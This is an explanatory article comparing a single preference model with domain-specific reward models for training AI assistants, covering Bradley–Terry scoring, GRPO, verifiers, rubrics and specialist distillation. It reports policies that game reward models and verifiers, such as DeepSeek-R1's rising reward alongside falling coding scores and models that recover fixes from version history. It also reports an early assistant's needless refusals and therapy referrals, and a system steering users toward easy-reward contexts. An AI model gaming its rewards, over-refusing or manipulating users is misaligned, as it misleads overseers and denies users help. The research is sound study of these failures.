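# One preference model or many domain-specific ones: which keeps an AI assistant's values consistent

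## How reward models steer an assistant, and what consistent values would mean

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a neural network that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge but no settled way of answering. They then train it further on scored answers, adjusting it until it usually gives high-scoring ones. Most of the scores come from other programs, because paying people to read every answer would be too expensive. A reward model is a model that scores answers to a prompt (the user's request).

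A developer can build one reward model for every kind of request, or separate ones for coding, medicine, open conversation and so on. Accuracy, cost and values all bear on that choice. An assistant constantly has to balance frankness against kindness, or usefulness against caution, and how it does so depends largely on whatever scored its answers in training. Different reward models can lead to different balances, so a user who moves from one kind of request to another may meet what looks like a different character.

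### From prompt to update

Later systems vary a design that OpenAI developed for InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to some 13,000 prompts. For a set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine model-written answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each recording which answer a person preferred, and the team trained a reward model to predict those choices.

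The main loop then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. For each prompt, the policy (the assistant being trained) generated an answer by sampling words from its own probabilities, so the same prompt could produce different answers. The reward model gave the answer a numerical score based on the prompt. An optimisation algorithm then changed the policy's parameters slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model, since a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what it was trained on.

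The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about 85% of the time. But in this loop, their judgment reached the policy only through the reward model, so any errors in the reward model reached it too.

### Scores that only compare

A reward model that learns from judgments about which of two answers is better is a preference model. The standard kind rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

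P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from the assumption that each answer has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

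The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves the prediction unchanged. This matters across domains because the constant can be different for every prompt. Suppose a preference model gives two poems, written for one prompt, scores of 2 and 1, and gives two programs, written for another prompt, scores of 7 and 6. It predicts 73% in both cases. If 500 is added to both poems' scores, the prediction is still 73%, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states in a lemma that two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt imply exactly the same preferences. A second lemma states that they also lead to the same optimal policy when training includes a drift penalty, so the constant does no harm as long as the policy learns from answers to the same prompt.

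Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should relate. The data can't settle whether the better of two poems should score higher than the worse of two programs. The InstructGPT team shifted all its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, but a single shift for the whole model doesn't fix one prompt's scores relative to another's. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion about domains in *ResponseRank*. If a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never one with the other, "cross-domain utility comparison is not grounded". The network will still score both, but which scores higher depends on how it happens to generalise.

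*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of ChatGLM, a Chinese assistant in public use, on tasks that included creative writing, mathematics and role-play. Scores differed so much between tasks that a high score alone was not enough to identify a good answer. The researchers therefore generated a reference answer to each prompt in advance and rewarded the policy for the margin by which its answer outscored the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that using the raw score as an absolute measure, for instance to block answers below a safety threshold, requires an extra calibration step.

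The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other, so it measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much the difference matters. Almost everyone will pick the answer with the correct spelling, while people split over how frankly to deliver bad news, so the spelling may well produce the larger gap. Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer the strength of a preference from other evidence, such as how quickly a person chose. A plain Bradley–Terry model also picks up some information about strength, but indirectly. In simulations with known true values and noise-free choices, the distances it learned correlated with the true ones at 0.53, compared with 0.67 for their method.

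### Comparing answers in groups

Much current training compares answers with one another as part of the update. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls "the workhorse" of training for reasoning. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the original work). The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

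If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the policy receives −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Adding 100 to every score, or multiplying every score by ten, doesn't change what the policy receives. If all the answers get the same score, the policy receives only zeros and the prompt provides no signal. *NGRPO* (2025) tries to fix this limitation.

*DeepSeekMath* justifies the method partly on the ground that reward models already learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. The method also removes one practical obstacle to using many graders (a grader, from here on, is anything that supplies a reward). A single training run can mix coding prompts, scored 0 or 1 by a test, with conversational prompts that another model rates from 1 to 10, and nobody has to put the two on a common scale. However, the division also flattens differences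 in importance, so two answers that score 4.9 and 5.1 affect the policy exactly as much as two that score 0 and 10.

### Verifiers, rubrics and judges that reason

Preference models are no longer the only graders, and some pipelines don't use them at all. When a task has a checkable result, developers use a verifier, a program that runs tests or compares the final answer with a known one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using verifiers for these tasks and, for everything else, a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in text before it gives a score. The team dropped conventional preference models. The policy network also serves as the generative reward model, and training improves both its answers and its judgments.

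Generative reward models often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, using a reference answer as a guide, and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In one version, those labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A judge model marked each criterion as met or not. The reward was the weighted share met, so a verifier is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

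Weights like these determine how criteria trade off against each other. An answer that meets two Important criteria and misses an Essential one earns 1.4, and an answer that does the reverse earns 1.0, so someone has decided, perhaps without noticing, that two Important criteria outweigh an Essential one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which left the weighing to the judge and meant nobody could read the weights. In their experiment, that version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it beat training on a judge's unguided ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. The explicit weights were easier to interpret but harder to tune.

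Written criteria do not fully determine the values either. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept a rubric fixed, changed only the model that applied it, and got measurably different policies. A single rubric can also combine different kinds of grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sends some criteria to a program and the rest to a judge model. The number of graders a developer has therefore depends on what is counted. A system with one judge and a new rubric for every prompt has one grader if we count judges, but thousands if we count rubrics.

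### Three ways to split a reward

Developers who decide that one score isn't enough can divide the scoring in different ways, and discussions of "multiple reward models" often conflate these ways.

Developers can send each prompt to a separate grader for its domain. A domain is a class of prompts that training treats alike, such as mathematics, coding or open conversation. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate copies of the model on separate domains, each with its own prompts and rewards, and then using more than ten of them as teachers for a single assistant.

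Developers can split a reward model by attribute, so that one answer receives several scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy, because a single number hides the trade-off in an answer that is safe but useless. The developer then needs a rule for combining the scores. For ChatGLM, Hou and colleagues instead told annotators to consider helpfulness and safety together and record one overall preference, and collected about 222,000 of these preferences. The annotators' choices reflect a trade-off between helpfulness and safety that nobody had to state.

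Developers can also train separate reward models for groups of annotators or users who want different things. The InstructGPT team tested how much these differences mattered among its own contractors by dividing them into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for contractors in the training groups to 69.6% for the held-out group. But the contractors all worked for the same company under the same instructions, so the small drop is weak evidence about populations that have strong disagreements.

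The groups question is about whose values an assistant should have, while the choice between one preference model and many domain-specific ones is about whether the assistant applies the same values with the same person when the subject changes. Splitting by attribute also matters here when developers use it to treat domains differently. For example, a safety score that counts only on prompts flagged as dangerous is effectively a domain-specific grader.

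### A rate of exchange between values

A good test of whether an assistant's values are consistent is how its rewards combine several qualities. Comparing behaviour works less well because helpful answers to a coding question and to a bereaved parent have almost nothing in common on the surface. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal scalar reward as the sum of an answer's scores on each dimension, with each score multiplied by that dimension's true weight. The ratio between two weights determines how much of one quality an answer may give up to gain a unit of another.

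Value consistency, in these terms, is a stable rate of exchange: the same trade-off between values in cases that differ in no relevant respect.

Suppose a developer trains a medical grader that gives candour three times the weight of comfort, and a grader for companion chat that gives comfort twice the weight of candour. These numbers are invented, and real preference models don't contain explicit weights like these that anyone could look up. The weights describe how a model's scores behave. A user has had a worrying test result, and the assistant could give a blunt answer, with full candour and no comfort, or one that softens the news.

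| Answer | Candour | Comfort | Medical grader (3 to 1) | Companion grader (1 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Softened | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The blunt answer scores 0.5 higher on candour and 0.8 lower on comfort than the softened one, so a grader ranks it higher only if it gives candour more than 1.6 times as much weight as comfort. The medical grader's weighting is above that ratio and the companion grader's is below it, so the medical grader ranks the blunt answer first and the companion grader ranks it second.

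The difference between the medical and companion graders can go unnoticed as long as oncology questions arrive in a medical setting and small talk arrives in a companion app. It causes trouble when a user of the companion app writes that the biopsy came back, that the letter says "invasive", and asks whether that is bad. This prompt belongs to both domains. Prompts that fit two domains or none make up the domain boundary, and in training a router, which can be a rule or a model, has to decide which grader scores the answers to them. Routing this prompt by app favours comfort, while routing it by subject favours candour. If the training data held no such prompt, no one made that choice, and the assistant's answer depends on which training prompts this one most resembles, so a small change of wording might change the answer.

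This definition works even though the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a constant in the scores undetermined. Adding 500 to both answers' scores does not change which answer wins, and neither does the rescaling in GRPO. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can determine how a grader trades one value against another. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the medical and companion graders give candour the same weight relative to other values, even though it makes no sense to ask which of them gives higher scores.

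The definition does not settle the question in favour of a single model either. A preference model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so if annotators favoured frankness on medical prompts and gentleness in companion chats, one network can learn both rates and switch between them without a router. Two separate preference models could also have been built to the same rate. Priorities shifted within the InstructGPT project, which used a single reward model. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which the team described as what it really cared about.

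Some variation in an assistant's answers is also appropriate. A patient choosing between treatments this week needs to hear the figure for their prognosis without softening, but someone who says they already know their prognosis and can't sleep may not. The answer should depend on what the user asked for, what they already know, and how the answer will affect them. It should not depend on the app's name alone, or on whether the user mentioned the biopsy before or after the weather. People will disagree about cases in between, such as whether choosing a companion app amounts to asking for gentleness, and a developer has to take a position on them however many reward models it uses.

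Much of the justified variation requires no change in the weights. If the user already knows the prognosis, the blunt answer tells them little that is new, so its candour might score 0.6 instead of 1. At the medical grader's rate of 3 to 1, the blunt answer then scores 1.8 and loses to the softened answer, which still scores 2.3. The assistant has become gentler without any change in its values. Someone who can see the terms of the sum can recognise arbitrary variation, because the weights change while the facts and the user's needs stay the same.

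A reward model can favour one answer over another even when there is no trade-off between them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should not score "red" far above "green". Such preferences are easy to recognise as arbitrary. In the biopsy example, the assistant was blunt in one window and soft in another, but an observer cannot tell from the two answers alone whether it read the user's needs differently or gave candour a different weight. Distinguishing these explanations takes matched prompts that keep the facts, the request and the stakes the same and change only the setting.

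## The case for one preference model everywhere

The most direct way to make an assistant weigh values against each other consistently is to have one preference model score all its responses, whether the user sends a biopsy letter, small talk or a broken program. Several well-known assistants began this way. Their developers' reports contain the best arguments for the design and much of the evidence against it.

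### Three assistants built on one model

In InstructGPT's ranking data, about 46% of prompts asked for new text such as stories, 12% were open questions, 11% were brainstorming and 8% were chat. The rest included rewriting, summarising and classification. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI scored all of these with one type of reward model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), even when the model being trained had 175 billion. A larger reward model would have needed much more computing power, and its training could be unstable.

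Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave the single-model design a harder test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained one preference model on the combined data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which training treated as the worse one.

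To see how the two kinds of data interacted, the team also trained preference models on mixtures from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons. A model trained on only one kind was right far less than half the time on the other, which is worse than guessing. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one, and a model trained only on helpfulness will choose it.

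Preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on both, and larger models handled the combination better. Giving the harmlessness data ten times its original weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). The conflict between the two goals is therefore a much weaker reason to train separate preference models when the models are large.

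Meta moved from two reward models in Llama 2 to one in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a single reward model "covering different capabilities", though its role was less direct than in InstructGPT. For each prompt, the latest chat model typically generated between 10 and 30 answers, the reward model selected the best, and Meta trained the next version to imitate the selected answers. In later rounds, Meta also used instructions to steer the candidate answers towards a suitable tone and format, which could differ between capabilities. A further stage trained the policy directly on human preference pairs, without a reward model. Llama 3 is therefore good evidence that one reward model can select examples across many domains, but weaker evidence about what happens when a policy is trained for a long time to maximise that model's score.

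### One set of trade-offs

Suppose a developer trains one preference model on medical comparisons and another on companion chat. Nothing in their training pushes the two models to balance candour and comfort in the same way. If a single model learns from both, every comparison adjusts the same parameters. What it learns about candour from a medical prompt will then tend to change its scores in companion chat too, which favours a consistent balance unless the data teach the model to treat the two domains differently.

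However, a single network can weigh values differently by topic. Bai and colleagues suggest that their preference model may be "learning to first classify the data and then choose a score", and that larger models may be more robust because they better separate reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the improvement with size shows that a large network can tell the two domains apart, but not that it applies the same trade-off in both.

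How the team collected its data makes this reading plausible. The crowdworkers judged either helpfulness or harm for each label, without being asked to weigh one against the other, and the network had to infer from the conversation which criterion applied. ChatGLM's annotators did have to weigh the two. One preference model probably produces one set of trade-offs only if the people labelling the data make those trade-offs themselves, by the same standard in every domain.

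### No router, and no doubtful prompts

With one preference model, no one has to decide which grader should score the biopsy message sent to a companion app. This matters because, as the worse-than-chance results show, a grader trained only on helpfulness will usually rank the worse answer higher when a router sends it a harmful request.

But if the network has learned to classify prompts first, it still contains a domain boundary, one that no one chose and no one can easily read. Early versions of Anthropic's assistant gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The model could score very well on hostile prompts by declining to answer, which is much easier to learn than being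 useful. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Even without a router, they had to set the balance between the two kinds of prompt by hand.

Separate rewards can also work better when prompts are easy to sort. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports a better trade-off between safety and needless refusal from two rewards than from a single preference model for all prompts. A moderation service scored answers to harmful prompts for harmfulness, and a general preference model scored answers to the rest. The researchers knew in advance which prompts were harmful, and they assigned the ambiguous ones to the general model. Their result is evidence against using a single preference model, but it doesn't show how well two rewards would work on requests that nobody has sorted.

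### Judgment that carries over to new domains

Expert labels are expensive, and some domains will never have many. If a preference model learns from common requests what makes an answer clear, relevant and honest, it may use what it learned to judge answers in domains with few training examples.

There is a fair amount of evidence that some of what a model learns from preferences in one domain carries over to others. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English and very little involved code, yet the assistant could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to their helpfulness and harmlessness data, and large preference models trained on the mixture lost no accuracy on either the summaries or the original data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), researchers used one English-language reward model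 to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's scores rose in all five categories of WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, including creative tasks (from 55.5 to 65.0) and coding (from 51.7 to 62.0).

These results mostly concern the trained assistant. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, tested the reward model itself. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in the style of a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host, and treated each character's answers as the preferred ones in that character's domain. Reward models trained only on this data picked the preferred answer 77.9% of the time on average. Models trained first on general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and then on this data, reached 83.1%. The preferences were simulated and largely about style. The final models were also specialists, so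 the experiment supports sharing general data at least as much as sharing one model.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared single and mixed rewards in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts, half mathematics and half chat, and varied only what scored the mathematics. A general reward model scored everything in the single-reward run, without seeing any correct answers, while a verifier checked the mathematics in the mixed run. The table also includes two runs on one kind of prompt, in which the general reward model scored all the answers.

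| Training prompts | What scored the mathematics | MATH500 (competition problems) | AIME (harder problems) | AlpacaEval 2 (open conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Mathematics and chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% |
| Mathematics and chat | Verifier | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% |
| Chat only | No mathematics prompts | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% |

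Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat barely lowered mathematics scores and greatly improved conversation. Adding the verifier helped a little on hard problems but made conversation somewhat worse. The last row weakens the support these results give to using one reward model. Training on chat alone raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, so most of the gain can't depend on the reward model's ability to grade mathematics. The experiment also covered only small models and single-turn answers, with no safety training.

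The main objection is that the most common kind of data dominates training. General English made up 82% of the comparisons behind Llama 3's reward model, while coding made up 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. If every comparison counts equally, a one-point gain in accuracy on general English outweighs an eleven-point loss on coding. A developer can give the smaller domains more weight, and the Anthropic results suggest that a large network can absorb such changes with little loss in accuracy. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and an average accuracy figure will hide it.

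Other work suggests the problem is real. *RM-OPD* (2026) identifies interference between domains as a limit on judges trained on a mixture of domains. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used one general reward model for its human-feedback stage. Training on the unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's published dataset noticeably damaged coding. Training on a more varied set, which the reward model struggled to score reliably, worsened scientific reasoning and instruction following.

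Pooled data can also hide differences between people, and splitting the reward model by domain wouldn't solve this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user, and no model reached 76% accuracy in any subject area.

### One model to audit

If a single model supplies every preference score, a developer can test it once, apply the result to the whole assistant, and have only one model to correct if the test finds a flaw. Bai and colleagues ran their preference model on a separate set of comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose correctly 86% of the time, but was confidently wrong in three cases. In each, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the answer it preferred was a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that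 gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538.

If a single preference model favours polished falsehoods, it would reward them in every domain, from medical and legal advice to homework help, until someone finds the flaw. A flaw in a specialised grader affects fewer prompts at first, although several graders may share it if they are trained on the same people's judgements. When Anthropic reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. On a sample of comparisons, the company's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

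A developer who uses one preference model for every reward still has good reason to keep a second one for auditing. The Anthropic team split its comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained a policy against one of them and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model supplying the reward gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors.

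### Narrow rules and a wider character

A newer argument concerns what the assistant learns about itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its general-access models. Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

The constitution compares guiding a model by clear rules with relying on its judgment. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to talk a model out of, but they fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. Judgment adapts better but is somewhat less predictable. Anthropic generally favours judgment and keeps a small set of absolute prohibitions for cases where errors would be too harmful.

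One of its reasons is that training even "quite narrow behavior" often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Suppose Claude learns to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person. It might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person, and carry that trait into other situations.

Askell and colleagues don't apply this to the number of reward models, but it extends naturally to that question. A grader that rewards every referral in emotional conversations is in effect a narrow rule. If training on it can later make the model hedge defensively in a code review, the developer can't confine the grader's values to its own domain. Graders with different trade-offs would then shape the same character inconsistently, which is a reason to make every reward express the same values.

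Some experiments support this. When OpenAI introduced its 2026 work on training for beneficial behaviour, it cited research in which narrow misbehaviour generalised into wider misalignment. But narrow training doesn't always spread. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that one intervention reduced misbehaviour on the targeted evaluations without improving results on separate tests the team had held back. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on conversations in which Claude advised users on difficult ethical situations, did improve behaviour in situations very different from the training material.

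Anthropic's own history also complicates the argument, because using a single preference model didn't stop a crude lesson from spreading. The early assistant learned from that model to recommend therapy to anyone who seemed displeased, which is almost exactly what the constitution warns against.

What a model learns from narrow training also seems to depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. Developers might therefore be able to prevent some bad generalisation by first explaining to the model the values behind the rewards, whether they use one preference model or several.

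## The case for a reward model for each domain

The argument for separate reward models begins with the fact that domains differ in how answers can be checked. A program can check a formal proof line by line, and a computer can run code to find out whether it works. Advice has no such test, so someone has to judge it, and sensible judges may disagree. A single preference model handles all three by predicting which of two answers a labeler would choose, which ignores the better tests available for proofs and code.

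### What counts as success

*Motif 3* (2026), a report by the South Korean company Motif Technologies, shows how much the criteria can differ within one assistant. The company trained seven specialists, which are copies of the model each trained on one kind of work, and used rewards to train six of them.

| Specialist | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 1 if a check written for the task finds the job done, 0 otherwise |
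| Professional work (reports, spreadsheets, slides) | A judge model compares the document with a reference, in both orders: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss |
| Long documents and abstention | 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Mathematics | A correct answer, according to a symbolic checker or, for open-ended proofs, a judge model |
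| Code and science | Passing tests, or a judge model's approval where no test will do |
| Chat (Korean tasks) | 0 for breaking any rule in a rubric; otherwise 0.5 to 1.5, depending on length |

The seventh specialist, for software engineering, had no reward. It learned by imitating attempts whose changes had passed the tests.

A preference model that scored all this work would have to guess from a transcript whether the commands had succeeded, which a simple check could determine. Motif's team chose not to train one policy against all its graders at once because some checks take much longer than others, rewards vary more in some domains, and mixing them "couples otherwise distinct failure modes". If answers start getting longer in a mixed run, for example, it is hard to tell which grader is rewarding the extra length.

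Domains may also need different training settings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, or from no penalty. A likely reason is that the penalty keeps outputs close to the kind of text a reward model can score accurately, which is unnecessary when a program scores the answer by comparing two numbers.

### Why a verifier is harder to fool

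A learned reward model estimates quality from features that accompanied good answers in its training data. Some of these features, such as a confident tone, usually but not always accompany good answers. Training a policy is a long search for high-scoring answers, and it finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. An arithmetic verifier checks whether the answer is correct, so it rejects 41 when the correct answer is 42, however polished the response is.

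When DeepSeek trained R1, its first widely known reasoning model, the policy learned to exploit the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek had built that reward model from 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge. As precautions, the company collected four judgments of each pair in random order, discarded close calls, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) still shows the reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage.

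Verifiers make mistakes too, but they mostly reject correct answers, which is less dangerous than accepting wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs for checking mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were correct, but on average the programs rejected 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format, such as "3 hours" where the answer key had "180 minutes". False rejections slow learning by discouraging good answers, but false acceptances can teach the policy to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

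Using a language model to check the answers reduces false rejections but brings back the risk of exploitation. When Huang and colleagues added one as a second opinion on rejected answers, the trained policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. But some models trained specifically as verifiers did better on a fixed test set and were easier to exploit during training. All the models that reasoned before giving a verdict were easy to fool with tricks such as empty characters or garbled text, while models that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

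The advantage of rules also shrinks as answers become harder to check. On general science questions, the programs marked fewer than 60% of correct answers as correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most on data that is hard to verify.

Language models can also exploit programs that check their work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites work on models that do this. In coding, passing tests don't show how the policy found the fix. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the Korean company Upstage deleted the version history from its practice software projects because a model could otherwise recover the correct fix from it. A verifier is therefore harder to fool only if someone who knows the domain has closed such loopholes, which is an argument for building graders separately for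 each domain.

### How DeepSeek-V4 trains a specialist

DeepSeek-V4's specialists start from the same base model. DeepSeek first fine-tunes each copy on good examples from one domain, such as mathematics or coding, to give it basic competence. The copy needs this competence for the next step, GRPO, because it can't learn from a group of answers that all fail.

DeepSeek then applies reinforcement learning with GRPO, using prompts and rewards from that domain. It also varies the penalty for long answers and the amount of text the model can use, to produce specialists with shorter or longer reasoning. Some specialists may therefore differ in the length of their reasoning and not in subject.

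A verifier grades tasks that have a checkable result. A generative reward model grades the rest. It replaced DeepSeek's conventional preference models and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, works with rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025), which applies rubrics to long research answers, gives one reason to prefer them: concrete criteria leave less room for the judge model's own biases.

DeepSeek was already moving towards using the policy as its own judge. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, and voting among several of its judgments raised its score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 87.0% to 89.6%.

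A model that gets better at reasoning should also get better at judging, and DeepSeek reports that V4 needed only a small set of human annotations. But when a model judges its own answers, it may miss the same errors it makes when writing them. Huang and colleagues also found this type of judge easy to fool, although they mostly tested models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and DeepSeek-V4 is far larger.

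DeepSeek does not explain whether the specialists share a judge. Its description, taken literally, makes each specialist the judge of its own domain. Ten or more judges would then develop separately, and the coding specialist and the instruction-following specialist could come to weigh frankness against tact quite differently. But DeepSeek could also have used one network to judge every domain and changed only the rubrics, which would be much closer to a single preference model. DeepSeek-V4 could therefore be an example of either design as far as values are concerned.

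### From two specialists to twelve

At the end of this process, DeepSeek trains one assistant to imitate all the specialists. Many other developers do the same, including Xiaomi (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). The number of specialists varies widely. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four for a model small enough to run on a user's device, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two.

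| Report | Specialists | Those concerned with conduct |
|---|---|---|
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 12 | Instruction following, human preference, safety, abstention |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than 10 | Instruction following, among the four domains it names |
| *Motif 3* | 7 | Chat, which includes safety; abstention, combined with long documents |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Six areas listed | Safety alignment |
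| *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* | 4 | Instruction following |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2 | One for helpfulness, safety and conversation |

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places two more models, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, in the same family. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) reports that Baichuan-M3 and GLM-5 use related methods.

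The developers mostly cite interference. Xiaomi's team describes a "see-saw" effect, where improving one skill makes another worse. The MNN-Pocket team points out that training on all domains together can pull the model in competing directions, while training on them one after another can make the result depend on the order.

The popularity of specialists shows that they are a practical way to organise training, but not that mixed training has to fail. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that a single mixed stage of reinforcement learning balanced V3.2's domains effectively and avoided the forgetting that often comes with multi-stage training, though it then replaced that stage in V4.

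The case for domain-specific graders doesn't depend on the case for training specialists separately, because a developer can use many graders without any specialists. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single training stage that covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some tasks used rules, some a judge with a reference answer, and some a reward model trained on human preferences.

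### Standards that belong to roles

The arguments above concern what a grader can measure, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) makes one that would apply even if a single model could measure everything perfectly. It argues that labelers who compare answers usually judge how good something is of its kind, such as how well a response follows instructions, rather than report what they want for themselves. These judgments depend on standards that vary with the task and the role. For example, the same person has different obligations as a parent and as a worker.

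Within a single context, people can usually say how much one value should count against another, such as cost against quality when they buy groceries or time against comfort when they plan a trip. Across contexts, they may have no settled way to weigh their values, and some values may not be comparable at all, but a single score for everything imposes a weighting anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on judgments from one context is unlikely to generalise to others, and that an AI system with a particular role should be held to the standards of that role.

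If they are right, a medical grader that rewards candour and a companion grader that rewards comfort can be consistent, because the assistant's role is a relevant difference. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings has failed as a doctor, but a friend who spends the evening talking about something else may be doing the right thing.

However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a problem with giving a system a different reward in each context. If the system tries to maximise its total reward, it has an incentive to get into contexts where reward comes easily and stay there. It might, for instance, persuade the user to ask for something easier. This incentive should be weak when a policy writes single answers under GRPO, because the policy can't change the prompt and each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. It could be stronger in training on long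 conversations, where what the assistant says early on affects what the user asks next. One remedy would be to build systems that have no preference between contexts, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

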